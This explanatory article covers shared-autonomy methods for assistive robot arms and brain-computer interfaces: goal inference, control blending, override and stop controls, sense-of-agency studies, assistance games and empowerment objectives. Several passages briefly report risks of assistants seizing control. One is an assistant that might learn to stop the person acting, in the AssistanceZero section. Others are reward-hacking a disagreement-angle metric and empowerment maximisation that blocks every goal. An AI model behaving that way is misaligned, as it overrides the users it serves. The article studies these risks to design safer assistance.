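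Twenty-six newcomers then steered a simulated robot with a keyboard, with other possible targets nearby. They succeeded in 94.6% of trials without assistance, 94.2% with hindsight optimization and 97.3% with RT-V2. Hindsight optimization sometimes pulled the robot to a neighbouring target, or held it there when the person was only passing. The researchers had also added a repelling force around obstacles, which made the robot bounce in narrow gaps, so the trials didn't test hindsight optimization alone. RT-V2 caused no collisions, but people failed to finish 2.7% of trials, including some in which it trapped the robot near the wrong target or blocked a detour.

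Experiments with monkeys revealed a larger problem, which a test with fixed targets would have missed. Two monkeys used brain implants to steer an on-screen robot around an obstacle, and succeeded 71.5% of the time with RT-V2 and 42.0% without it. In another experiment, one monkey's target moved partway through. The monkey succeeded 67.4% of the time with RT-V2 and 79.7% without it, because RT-V2 had often already assigned high confidence to the old target and overrode the monkey's late change of direction.

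### Learning without a list of goals

*Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning* (Reddy, 2018) describes an early method that can work without a list of goals, a model of the user or a model of the surroundings. The method trains a neural network to estimate the total reward expected to follow each action. The network receives the state of the scene and the user's current command. The reward combines general terms, such as a penalty for crashing, with the user's own signal of success or failure at the end.

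The agent keeps every action whose value is close enough to the best, and from these it picks the one most like the user's command. A tolerance between 0 and 1 sets what counts as close enough. Suppose the network values a move towards the cup at 10, straight ahead at 8, towards the pill box at 4 and backwards at 0, and the user pushes towards the pill box. With a tolerance of 0.3, an action needs a value of at least 7, so the arm goes straight ahead. With a tolerance of 0.6, the minimum is 4, so the arm does exactly what the user asked. If the network has learnt that driving into the jug is bad, the agent excludes that movement even though it lies halfway between two good ones.

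Reddy's team tested the method on the video game Lunar Lander and on a real quadrotor. In the game, the agent kept the craft stable but did not receive the location of the landing site. On the quadrotor, it received the landing location but not which object the pilot wanted the camera to face. People and agents together clearly outperformed either alone in tasks where each had information the other lacked.

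The method needs a lot of training data, which is tiring for a person to provide, so the team first trained the agent in simulation, without a person. The values also reflect what earned rewards in the past, so if a user has asked for the cup every day for a month, a move towards the pill box may have such a low value that the agent excludes it. Reddy also warns that ignoring people's commands makes the commands worse, since people steer by watching what their actions do.

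*Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020) reduces the agent's influence over the goal by training it to change the person's command as little as possible while satisfying constraints that apply whatever the goal is. On a robot arm, such constraints might keep a full cup level and the gripper away from the user's face, while letting the user choose between water and pills. The method improved performance in Lunar Lander and a simulated quadrotor task. Constraints help less when a person's joystick has too few axes, because the agent then needs to supply movements as well as limit them.

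### A copilot for a brain-computer interface

Researchers have also applied RL to shared control for people who steer with brain signals. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a study published that year in Nature Machine Intelligence. Three people without motor impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down wore EEG caps. They moved a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for half a second, and used a robot arm to move four blocks.

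The system's decoder used a neural network and a Kalman filter, which smooths noisy estimates over time, to turn brain activity into movement commands. The AI copilot then helped complete the movement. Sangjoon Lee, a member of the research team, explains in Hart (2025), *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis*, that the copilot inferred intent from the decoder's output, recent movements, the task and its surroundings, such as video of the arm. Lee describes the copilot's RL model as relatively simple.

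All four participants were significantly faster with the copilot. The paralysed man's cursor performance was almost four times as high with it, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*. He moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not complete the task without it. But he was one person, and his arms were not paralysed, unlike those of many people who would need such a device. Eduardo Fernández, a neuroengineer commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, adds that the tasks were not designed to resemble daily activities.

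These results don't show how much of the gain came from the machine. The paralysed man needed the copilot to finish the block task, but it relied on his signals to infer what he intended. In *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Nagarajan (2026) warns that a task score can rise while the user's control falls if the assistance dominates the movement, and proposes holding the decoded brain signal constant while varying the assistance. Researchers could do this by replaying a recorded signal with the copilot on and off, although a live user would have reacted to the different movement. They could also give the copilot random signals. With eight equally likely targets, it should then choose the right one about one time in eight, and any success above that rate with real signals would have to come from the person.

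### Showing the guess through movement

A user can correct a wrong guess only after noticing it, which is difficult when the cup and the pill box stand side by side and the same movement suits both. Liu and colleagues make the robot's movement legible, meaning that it shows which goal the robot has inferred. They score each possible movement by how much more likely a person would be to make it when pursuing the inferred goal than when pursuing the closest alternative:

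legibility = log [P(movement | inferred goal) / P(movement | closest alternative)]

Suppose a straight movement has a probability of 0.30 if the goal is the cup and 0.28 if it is the pill box, so its legibility is 0.07. A curve that swings out to the cup's side might have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05, for a legibility of 1.39. The robot chooses the movement with the best combination of legibility and progress, and the designer sets the weight on legibility.

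In a simulation, 20 participants steered towards one of two neighbouring targets. The researchers paused each trial halfway and asked which target the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, participants answered correctly 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. A moderate weight on legibility raised this to 96%, and a high weight to 99%, though some participants found the high setting too assertive. On a real arm, 15 participants used 27% less joystick effort with legible movement, but the average task took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9.

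The reduced effort suggests that people let go sooner once they could see that the robot had understood them. It is unclear whether they would also catch mistakes sooner, because Liu and colleagues did not test a robot that was confident and wrong. They acknowledge that such a robot could be harder to ignore. It could also be harder to correct. Their rule allows α to reach 0.8, and at that level the arm keeps moving in the robot's direction at 60% of full speed even when the person pushes fully the other way.

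### Override, veto and stop

An override replaces the robot's command with the user's. SAPS does this whenever the joystick command is larger than a thousandth of a unit, so a constant tremor could shut out help that the user wants. When the user lets go, the robot takes full control, both in SAPS and in the system by Liu and colleagues. The arm therefore carries on even if the user released the joystick because they were tired or wanted it to wait.

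How long an override lasts also matters. When a SAPS user opens or closes the gripper on the real arm, the robot cannot undo this for five seconds. After that, it can, so a user who has put the pill box down for good may have to put it down again.

A veto lets the user reject what the robot is doing without steering it. Some systems detect the brain's response to seeing an error, so a veto requires no movement. But *Multiagent Copilot Approach for Shared Autonomy between Human EEG and TD3* (2023) points out that this limits users to "pass" and "stop". If only a cup and a pill box are on the table, rejecting one shows that the user wants the other. With eight objects offered in random order, a user would need an average of 3.5 vetoes before the robot offered the right one. And if the system misses the brain's response, the robot continues with the action the user rejected.

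A stop control halts the device whatever the agent has inferred. It must be separate from the blend, because a centred joystick contributes (0, 0), and at α = 0.75 the arm would keep moving at three quarters of the robot's commanded speed. In *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human*, Zou, Gamez and colleagues (2025) had their participant steer and set the speed by moving a cursor with a brain-computer interface, and the final version added a separate "click" for a full stop. With it, the participant drove through a simulated town with traffic as proficiently as a comparison group without motor impairments. A stopped robot arm should keep its grip on a full cup and stay still until the user restarts it.

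Machines can also override people. In the monkey experiments with an obstacle, RT-V2 took full control for 150 milliseconds whenever a command was about to cause a collision. The same rule on a wheelchair-mounted arm would prevent many accidents, but it would also stop a user from deliberately nudging a jug aside to reach a cup.

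## Does more automation reduce the sense of control?

Raising α, the robot's share of control, often makes an assistive robot arm quicker and less tiring to use, but may also make the user feel less in control. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) found that the sense of agency fell as α rose, and they warn that people may misuse or abandon a device they don't feel they control. In several other experiments, people felt more in control with help than without it, so the effect depends on what the automation does and what researchers ask about.

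### How researchers measure the feeling

Researchers usually measure the sense of control with a questionnaire. Collier and colleagues asked people how much they agreed with four statements, such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". People think before they answer such questions, so their answers may also reflect whether the task went well or what they believe about the machine.

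Intentional binding is an indirect measure of the sense of agency, based on people's tendency to underestimate the delay between their action and an event they cause. If a tone sounds 400 milliseconds after a key press, someone who feels responsible for the tone might guess 300 milliseconds, while someone who doesn't might guess 380. Researchers treat the shorter guess as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

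In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues used this measure in a flight simulator. Participants avoided another aircraft by choosing a new heading, entering it and pressing a button to engage it. As the researchers automated more of these steps, participants' estimates of the delay before the success message grew longer, and their ratings of their own control fell. The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes a similar study by Coyle and colleagues, in which a computer helped people aim a mouse. Binding persisted with mild help but weakened significantly with medium and high levels of help.

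Intentional binding has limits as a guide for assistive devices. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) note in *Preserving Sense of Agency* that researchers have recently questioned whether such measures predict outcomes for users. The method also works best with one distinct action and one distinct result, but someone steering a robot arm acts continuously for many seconds.

The comparator model is a leading explanation of the feeling of control. According to this model, people predict the outcome of an action and compare the prediction with what happens. If a user pushes the joystick right and the arm moves right, the two match and the movement feels like the user's own. If the arm instead swings forward to the pill box, they don't match and the feeling weakens. Collier and colleagues point out that the model may explain this immediate feeling but not the judgement people make when they fill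 in a questionnaire.

### What happened as α rose

Collier and colleagues recruited 24 people, most aged 30 or under, from a general pool of volunteers. Participants used a joystick to guide a seven-joint arm to a small can at five levels of α (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), without knowing which level was in use. The system had the target's location and always pointed its own command straight at the can. The joystick still set the speed, so even at α = 1 the arm stopped when the user let go.

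Scores on all four statements fell as α rose, with most of the drop in the middle of the range. The differences between 0 and 0.25 and between 0.75 and 1 were not statistically significant, but those between all other pairs of levels were. Giving the robot a quarter of the control may therefore barely reduce users' sense of agency, although 24 people are too few to rule out a small loss. The robot never went for the wrong object, so the experiment also shows that even correct help can weaken the sense of agency.

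Agency scores tended to be higher when paths were longer and less efficient (r = 0.52, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Part of this correlation comes from the study's design. At α = 1 the gripper takes the shortest path, a straight line, and participants gave low agency scores. Combining all five levels would therefore link long paths with high scores even if, within each level, people who felt more in control steered as efficiently as the rest. In some attempts at high α, the path was nearly straight and the agency score was above the middle of the scale, so people don't always have to give up efficiency to feel in control.

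The researchers then gave participants a dial to set α themselves while they grasped a water bottle or a golf ball on a tee. In 53.6% of the 192 trials, α averaged close to 0.5. It averaged around 1 in about 20% and was 0 in 4.7%. The dial started at 0.5 in every trial, so the values near 0.5 may not reflect a preference for an equal share. In two thirds of trials, participants didn't change it while moving the arm, and Collier and colleagues suspect that using the dial took too much attention. Starting the dial at a random level would show how much of the result came from preference rather than the default.

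### The disagreement angle

An agent cannot stop every few seconds to give its user a questionnaire. Collier and colleagues therefore propose a substitute that it can calculate continuously, the angle between the user's command and the movement the arm makes:

θ = arctan2(|output × user|, output · user)

The first term, from the cross product, measures how far the output points sideways from the user's command. The second, the dot product, measures how far it points along that command. The angle is 0° when the two directions match and 180° when they are opposite.

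In the earlier blending example, the user pushes right, (1, 0), and the robot heads straight ahead, (0, 1). At α = 0.5, both terms are 0.5, so the angle is 45°. The angle changes with α as follows.

| Robot's share, α | Output | Disagreement angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0° |
| 0.25 | (0.75, 0.25) | 18° |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 45° |
| 0.75 | (0.25, 0.75) | 72° |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 90° |

In this example the angle grows fastest in the middle of the range, where agency scores also dropped most in the experiment. This fits the comparator model, but the limits of a five-point scale could explain it more simply. People who give nearly the highest score at 0.25 and nearly the lowest at 0.75 have little room to go further at the ends of the range.

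In the experiment, larger average angles were associated with lower agency scores. However, Collier and colleagues offer the angle as a measure of the immediate feeling, and they checked it against a questionnaire that they say measures judgement. The formula also fails when the user pulls straight back against a robot moving forward and α is 0.5, because the output is (0, 0), which has no direction. Most programming languages then return an angle of 0°, which would record complete opposition as perfect agreement.

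### When help makes people feel more in control

In contrast, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, found that some automation increased people's sense of control. Sixty non-disabled adults used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar. They were not told that a computer was reducing the distance between the cursor and the centre by a set percentage. They felt more in control when the computer removed 33% of their error than when it removed none. Their ratings then levelled off, and began to decline only when automation passed 90%. Under full automation, when the joystick did nothing, they felt less in control than with no help.

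Secrecy may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation. Ueda and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues in which people used two keys to move a dot into a square, and the computer kept the dot from moving away from the square. People felt more in control with this help, and a later experiment found the same effect when participants knew the computer was helping.

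A more likely explanation is that the help in the tracking task interfered less with what people were trying to do. The cursor has only one right place at each moment, and the computer moved it closer to that place. A person can reach a can by many routes, perhaps moving left first and then forward, but Collier's robot always pulled towards the straight line. It could therefore help the person reach the can while overriding their route. The questionnaire also asked people about the arm's movement, not whether they got what they wanted. Neither experiment varied these factors separately, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

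Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Shared Autonomy*, also found higher ratings of control with help. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, operated a pair of robot arms by moving two handles. Those without help rated their overall control at 5.80 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.50 in a group whose help depended on the geometry of the task and 7.40 in a group helped when a model detected sustained frustration, stress, fatigue or sadness. While helping, the system took over one arm completely. The model's estimates of people's states matched their own reports only 26% of the time, so the higher ratings are weak evidence that it detected how they felt. The groups were also small and contained different people.

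People can feel in control even without giving commands. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) uses the term implicit control for an autonomous robot that adjusts to a person's natural behaviour. The study examined comments from users of two feeding robots. WAFFLE uses sensors in a pair of glasses to detect chewing, speech and head movement, and waits until the person seems ready for another bite. CRAFTT uses facial expressions, head movement and gaze to adjust how fast and how close it brings the food. Of the relevant comments, 11 of 15 about WAFFLE and 13 of 15 about CRAFTT described feeling in control when the robot seemed to respond.

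People's sense of control depended on the robot correctly detecting what they were doing. When WAFFLE failed to detect that someone was still chewing, that person had to keep watching the robot, and some people felt they had to hold unnaturally still. A few preferred a version that waited for them to open their mouth, because they could use this as a deliberate signal. Only two of the 43 participants across the two studies had motor impairments, and one of them said of WAFFLE, "I'm in control of the meal."

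People can also keep a sense of control by deciding in advance what the robot will do. Yang and colleagues asked 21 people aged 18 to 34 to imagine using four household robots and to rate their sense of control, responsibility and related feelings on a five-point scale. In their statistical model, ratings were lower than for a robot the user steered by 0.87 points for an autonomous robot the user had programmed, 1.88 points for an autonomous robot its manufacturer had programmed, and 2.00 points for a robot steered by a hired operator. Who decided the robot's behaviour therefore seemed to matter more than whether the robot acted autonomously.

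The participants were judging descriptions, however, and the description of the user-programmed robot also said that the user could take over with a controller. That option may explain some of the robot's advantage. Participants wanted more control when they thought a task was risky, such as making a snack for a child with allergies. A user might likewise let a robotic arm fetch a cup by itself but want to supervise it when it handles the pill box.

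More manual control doesn't guarantee a stronger sense of agency either. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026), 30 healthy adults worked in pairs to serve food and drink in a simulated kitchen. They used brain signals, eye movements and a jaw clench to control robots at three levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, participants steered the robot by looking at directions on the screen. At the middle level, they chose a destination and the robot drove there. At the highest level, they chose only the food or drink.

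Pairs completed the task in 13.3% of attempts at the lowest level of autonomy, 80.0% at the middle level and 66.7% at the highest, full automation. The level of autonomy had a weak overall effect on positive feelings of agency (p = 0.046), but no two levels differed significantly. The comparison closest to significance favoured the middle level over full automation (p = 0.065). Participants generally preferred full automation, which took much less effort. The result also depends on the interface, because people selected objects with their eyes at the lower two levels but used brain signals under full automation, and the software decoded those signals with only 59% accuracy when there were two options.

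### What disabled users said and did

Kim, Hazlett and colleagues (2010), in *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, randomly assigned ten people with spinal cord injuries to one of two ways of using a robot arm. Each person had one session a week for three weeks. In manual mode, users controlled the gripper's position and rotation. In automatic mode, they clicked on an object in a camera image and the arm fetched it.

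The automatic group needed far fewer commands. The manual group improved with practice, and *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) reports that the two groups had comparable task times by the end. The laboratory's own account, *Clinical Activities* (Assistive Robotics Lab at UCF), adds that automation still saved time over the whole study when objects were on a shelf near the floor, where they were harder to grasp.

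The automatic mode took less effort but did not make users more satisfied. On a scale from −3 to +3 for the device's effect on a person's life, the automatic group averaged 2.00 and the manual group 2.19. That gap is too small to show that people preferred manual control, especially since each person used only one mode. The automatic group scored higher on self-esteem, 1.90 against 1.70. The scale measures competence, adaptability and self-esteem, but not the sense of agency directly. In interviews, users said they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but liked being in charge in manual mode.

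Kim and colleagues also found that people who needed more clicks tended to be less satisfied. This correlation was strong in the automatic group (r = −0.90) but weak in the manual group (r = −0.30). The researchers suggest that people tolerate their own difficulties better than the machine's. The groups were so small, though, that one or two people could have produced this difference.

*Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) studied a robot arm that feeds people with a fork. Ten people with mobility impairments tried it in the laboratory, and eight more people watched videos of an actor using it. In the low-autonomy version, users chose how the fork speared the fruit, how it approached their mouth and when. The other versions automated one of these choices. The researchers found no significant differences between the versions. This gives little reason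 to prefer any of them, but it doesn't show that they were equally good.

Even the low-autonomy version planned and carried out the arm's movements, so the study did not compare automation with steering by joystick. One participant, who had a robot arm with no autonomous features, estimated that feeding himself one piece of fruit with it would take about 45 minutes. Trials in the study took 1.5 minutes on average.

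Two participants said they wanted a lot of automation but also control over one particular thing, which a single value of α can't represent. A man with quadriplegia wanted to give one command and have the robot decide everything except its speed. Another participant generally favoured automation, but wanted the robot to ask what to do after it failed to pick something up.

### From feeling in control to having control

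People usually discover whether they could have done something else only by trying to do it, and everyone in the tracking experiment by Ueda and colleagues was trying to follow the bar. If a participant had instead tried to steer 100 pixels away from the bar's centre, the cursor would have gone 100 pixels away with no automation, 67 at 33% automation, and only 10 at 90%. Participants had therefore lost almost all their power to do something different before their sense of control began to decline.

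People can also feel more in control than they are. One CRAFTT participant said they felt able to stop the robot with their reactions, but CRAFTT adjusts its speed and final distance from the person, which is not a reliable way to stop it. People can underestimate their control too. Yang's participants expected to feel less in control of a robot that followed their own program than of one they steered, even though they would have decided what the programmed robot did.

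People's sense of control partly reflects the choices they really have. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes one experiment in which people reported a stronger sense of agency when they had more options, and another in which they reported a weaker one when someone ordered them to act. But people can respond only to options they know about, so their sense of control may not change when an assistant hides one.

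This matters if designers use the feeling of control as a reward in RL. An agent rewarded for a small disagreement angle could learn to follow the user, but it would earn the same reward if the user learnt to push wherever the arm was already going. When the user and the arm both head for the cup, the angle is 0° even at α = 1, where the joystick's direction has no effect. Researchers can test actual control by asking users to change their target partway through and recording whether the arm follows. The RT-V2 experiment in which a monkey's target moved was a test of this kind.

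### From non-disabled participants to disabled users

Collier and colleagues say that their findings cannot be applied directly to disabled users, who may experience agency differently. A non-disabled participant can compare the robot with their own hand, while someone who can't lift a cup may compare it with waiting for a carer or spending 45 minutes on a piece of fruit. A loss of control that seems large to the non-disabled participant may therefore seem minor to the disabled user.

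Researchers can't assume that disabled people will value direct control more than nondisabled people do, either. Douglas and colleagues suggest that a sense of agency would matter more to people with severe motor impairments than it did to their healthy participants, but they did not test this. In the feeding study, participants with greater mobility limitations gave higher ratings on questions about control, effort and daily use, and the researchers found no sign that the effect of the autonomy level depended on a person's limitations. But the man with quadriplegia who tested SAPS ranked direct control first, even though assistance saved him time.

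A tremor could reverse the relationship between assistance and the sense of agency. Suppose a user intends to move right towards the cup, (1, 0), but a tremor turns the push into (1, 1). If the robot infers the intention correctly and moves the arm right, the comparator model would predict a stronger sense of agency, provided the user compares the movement with the one they intended. The disagreement angle would still be 45°, the same as when the robot pulled the arm halfway towards the wrong object, and an agent would have to reproduce the tremor to keep the angle small.

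## Can an agent widen a person's options without knowing their goals?

If an agent acts on its best guess about a person's goal, how well it helps depends on how accurate that guess is. Researchers have developed two training objectives to address this problem. In an assistance game, the agent tries to maximise the person's reward while remaining uncertain what that reward is. An agent that maximises empowerment instead tries to increase how much the person's actions can influence what happens next, without considering their goal.

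### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions in state s, and θ is what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. Both try to maximise the expected total reward.

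This uncertainty gives the robot a reason to attend to the person. In the earlier example, where only the wanted object earned points, an agent that was 80% sure of the goal earned 11 on average by acting at once. If it first asks a one-second question that reveals the goal, it earns 14, so it needs no separate reward for asking. It also has a reason to defer, because a user who pulls the joystick back gives evidence that the current movement will lower the reward the agent is trying to earn. But these reasons last only while the agent is in doubt. Above 95% certainty, asking earns less than acting at once.

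The person also has a reason to teach the robot what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of someone who can make two items, each a paperclip or a staple, before a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. Working alone, they would make two paperclips, and a robot that took this as a preference for paperclips would make 90 more, worth 45.9. If they make one of each instead, they lose 0.02 but show that they value the two almost equally. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. A joystick user does something similar when they steer the arm well clear of the pill box to show that they want the cup.

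Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan around its changing beliefs, and earlier experiments used fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft, a game in which players place and break blocks. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, and only the person could see the blueprint. Each correct block earned both of them 1 point, and each wrong one lost them both 1 point.

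A standard RL algorithm learnt to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. During training, a search procedure uses these predictions to simulate sequences of moves and choose promising actions. The assistant trained with a simulated user that the researchers built from 18 recorded sessions with five people.

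Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that when they corrected AssistanceZero by breaking one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them, which would be valuable to someone who finds each movement tiring.

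The reward counts correct blocks no matter who places them, so an assistant that knew the blueprint would have no reason to leave any of the building to the person. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks can make this worse. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this while working to improve the standard algorithm, and they warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from acting so that it could act instead. The participants also had a fixed blueprint, so the study did not test help for someone still deciding what to build.

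### When the right goal is missing or out of reach

Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. Suppose the user wants a spoon that lies beyond the cup, but the agent's list contains only the cup and the pill box. With the likelihoods used earlier (0.7 for the cup and 0.4 for the pill box), after five pushes to the left the agent gives the cup a probability of 94%, because the cup fits the pushes better than the pill box does, though both are wrong.

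*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when an assistant's list of possible goals leaves out the person's true goal. In the simulation, four blocks trapped a person on a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks to help them reach a goal. The person always succeeded when the assistant considered two goals and one was correct, but only 55% of the time when the correct goal was missing. In the failures, the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so it never moved the block. Listing every square as a possible goal left the assistant too uncertain, and the person succeeded only half the time.

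Even a goal on the list can be impossible to communicate. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) analyse a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes from blocks. The person's next block has to go at the side for the first shape, but can go equally well at the side or the top for the second. Someone who wants the first shape therefore always chooses the side, while someone who wants the second does so half the time, so a block at the side doubles the odds of the first shape. If the robot initially gave the second shape a probability above two thirds, that shape is still more likely after the odds double, so the robot completes it whatever the person does.

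Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is for the robot to treat the person's action as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted the second shape would do better to put the block on top, because that rules out the first. The robot can therefore infer from a block at the side that the person wants the first shape. They prove that this restores the person's control in tasks where one action can settle the goal, and argue that it makes the robot more responsive even when people don't signal deliberately. But a more responsive robot would also respond more to unintended pushes from a user with a tremor.

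### Measuring options in bits

Empowerment does away with the list of goals. Its usual definition is the channel capacity between a person's actions and later states:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing the person's actions A reduces uncertainty about the later state S′. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions, so the result describes what they could bring about, whether or not they do. Engineers use the same quantity for the most information a telephone line can carry, with the message sent in place of the actions and the message received in place of the later state.

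If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Suppose a wheelchair user in a hallway can enter only two rooms because the other doors are shut. Their empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If an agent opens doors to six more rooms, their empowerment rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The agent has helped without knowing where the user wants to go. Opening a second door into the same room would not raise empowerment, and neither would opening a door too narrow for the wheelchair.

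Unreliable control lowers empowerment. If a user can choose between the cup and the pill box but the arm brings the wrong one 10% of the time, their empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1. If the arm always brings the cup, their empowerment is 0, even if they feel in control. Empowerment therefore measures part of agency itself rather than the feeling of it, but it doesn't measure whether people get what they want. An arm that always swaps the two objects also scores 1 bit, because the user's action still determines the result. A user who knows about the swap can ask for the other object, but one who doesn't know gets the wrong object every time.

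### From random simulations to learned estimates

Du and colleagues trained assistants by adding empowerment to an ordinary reward:

reward = task reward + c × the person's empowerment

The designer sets the weight c. In the grid, an assistant that maximised empowerment freed the trapped person every time. The person took 4.8 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 2.6 when the assistant inferred the goal from a short, correct list.

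Exact empowerment takes too long to compute in real time, so the researchers used a rough substitute in their user study. The program simulated ten random action sequences from the current state and measured how widely the final positions were spread. Twenty people played Lunar Lander with two copilots, neither of which could see the landing site. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the copilot trained for empowerment and 17% with the other. They also rated their control higher with the empowerment copilot (4.7 against 3.6 out of 7), but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

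The empowerment copilot learnt to slow and steady the craft, which gave players less sideways thrust but made the craft easier to guide. When the researchers set c too high, the copilot hovered and prevented players from landing. This follows from the objective, because a craft in the air can reach many more places than one that has landed.

Random simulations work poorly in complicated settings. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, found that with more blocks in the grid, AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They instead measure effective empowerment, the influence a person's actions have given how the person actually behaves. Their method is contrastive: neural networks learn to distinguish states that really followed an action from states taken from other moments. The assistant's reward compares two predictions,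 one that uses the person's action and one that doesn't:

reward = log [P(later state | current state, person's action) / P(later state | current state)]

Suppose a push to the left leads to the cup 90% of the time, and the user's actions overall lead to it 50% of the time. The reward for reaching the cup after that push is log₂(0.9 / 0.5), or 0.85 bits. If every action leads to the cup equally often, the reward is 0.

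Myers and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated cook trained on recordings of people. No real people took part. In a cramped kitchen, their assistant and the cook scored 91 points. An assistant that moved at random scored 69, one that inferred the cook's reward scored 39, and AvE scored 5. They also prove that effective empowerment sets a minimum for the average reward a person can earn over a long period, but they assume that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states. This assumption fails for someone who wants a drink, because they care more about some positions of the cup than others.

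### Stopping at the next decision

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code while a programmer types. The method, Empower, is based on the observation that predictable typing does little to shape the result, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

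To create training examples, the researchers cut finished programs at random points and had a language model calculate the probability of the text after each cut. They kept the longest stretch of that text whose total probability stayed above a threshold, and trained the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

Suppose a user is typing "Please bring me the cup" to a carer. After "Please", the next three words might have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.95, whose product is 0.81. If "cup" has a probability of 0.5, including it lowers the product to 0.41. With the threshold of 0.8 that the researchers used in simulation, the example ends before "cup" and leaves the choice to the user. In their study with people, they used a threshold of about 0.06, which would let the assistant learn to write "cup" too.

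In a double-blind study, eighteen people worked on a programming problem with Empower and with an untrained version of the same model, whose suggestions had a length limit. Of these participants, 78% said they would enjoy using Empower more. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and deleted less of what they accepted. Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long, so participants may simply have liked being interrupted less. The study did not measure who made the important decisions. In simulation, with a language model as the programmer, Empower also beat assistants trained to write suggestions of a fixed length. All the tests used competitive programming problems.

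Predictable actions can still be important. A robot arm with a similar rule would treat evening pills as routine and leave the user no room to decide against taking them. An agent would need a separate rule for decisions that matter even when they are easy to predict.

### Whose abilities does the agent assume?

No study of these methods reports testing them with disabled users. The participants were 16 Minecraft players, 20 Lunar Lander players and 18 programmers.

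An agent's estimate of a person's empowerment depends on which actions it thinks they can take. The assistant in the AvE grid assumed that the person could move into any free neighbouring square. If all eight doors are open but six have raised thresholds, a wheelchair user can use only two and has 1 bit of empowerment. An agent that assumes its user can walk calculates 3 bits and finds nothing to improve. The correct figure can also change during the day as the user tires.

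Effective empowerment adapts to the individual because it uses their observed behaviour, but that behaviour reflects what has been possible so far. If a user gave up reaching for the top shelf years ago, the agent gets no evidence that bringing things down from it would increase the user's influence.

### Wanting one outcome more than many options

People often give up options to get something they want. Myers and colleagues use the example of a family that has a child and then has fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An agent that protected the family's options would be working against what the family wanted.

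Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that maximising empowerment can put every goal out of reach. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One assistant blocks all four goals but lets the person operate seven unrelated switches. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. A second assistant freezes the switches and lets the person reach one goal, at any of the three steps, or none. That gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 sequences, or 3.7 bits. An agent that maximises empowerment would therefore act like the first assistant and block all four goals.

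*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes one way to do this. The agent considers a wide range of goals the person might have, so it doesn't need to know the current one. For each goal, it estimates the probability that the person would succeed if they tried. In the example, these probabilities add up to 0 with the switches and 4 with the useful assistant, so the agent makes the right choice.

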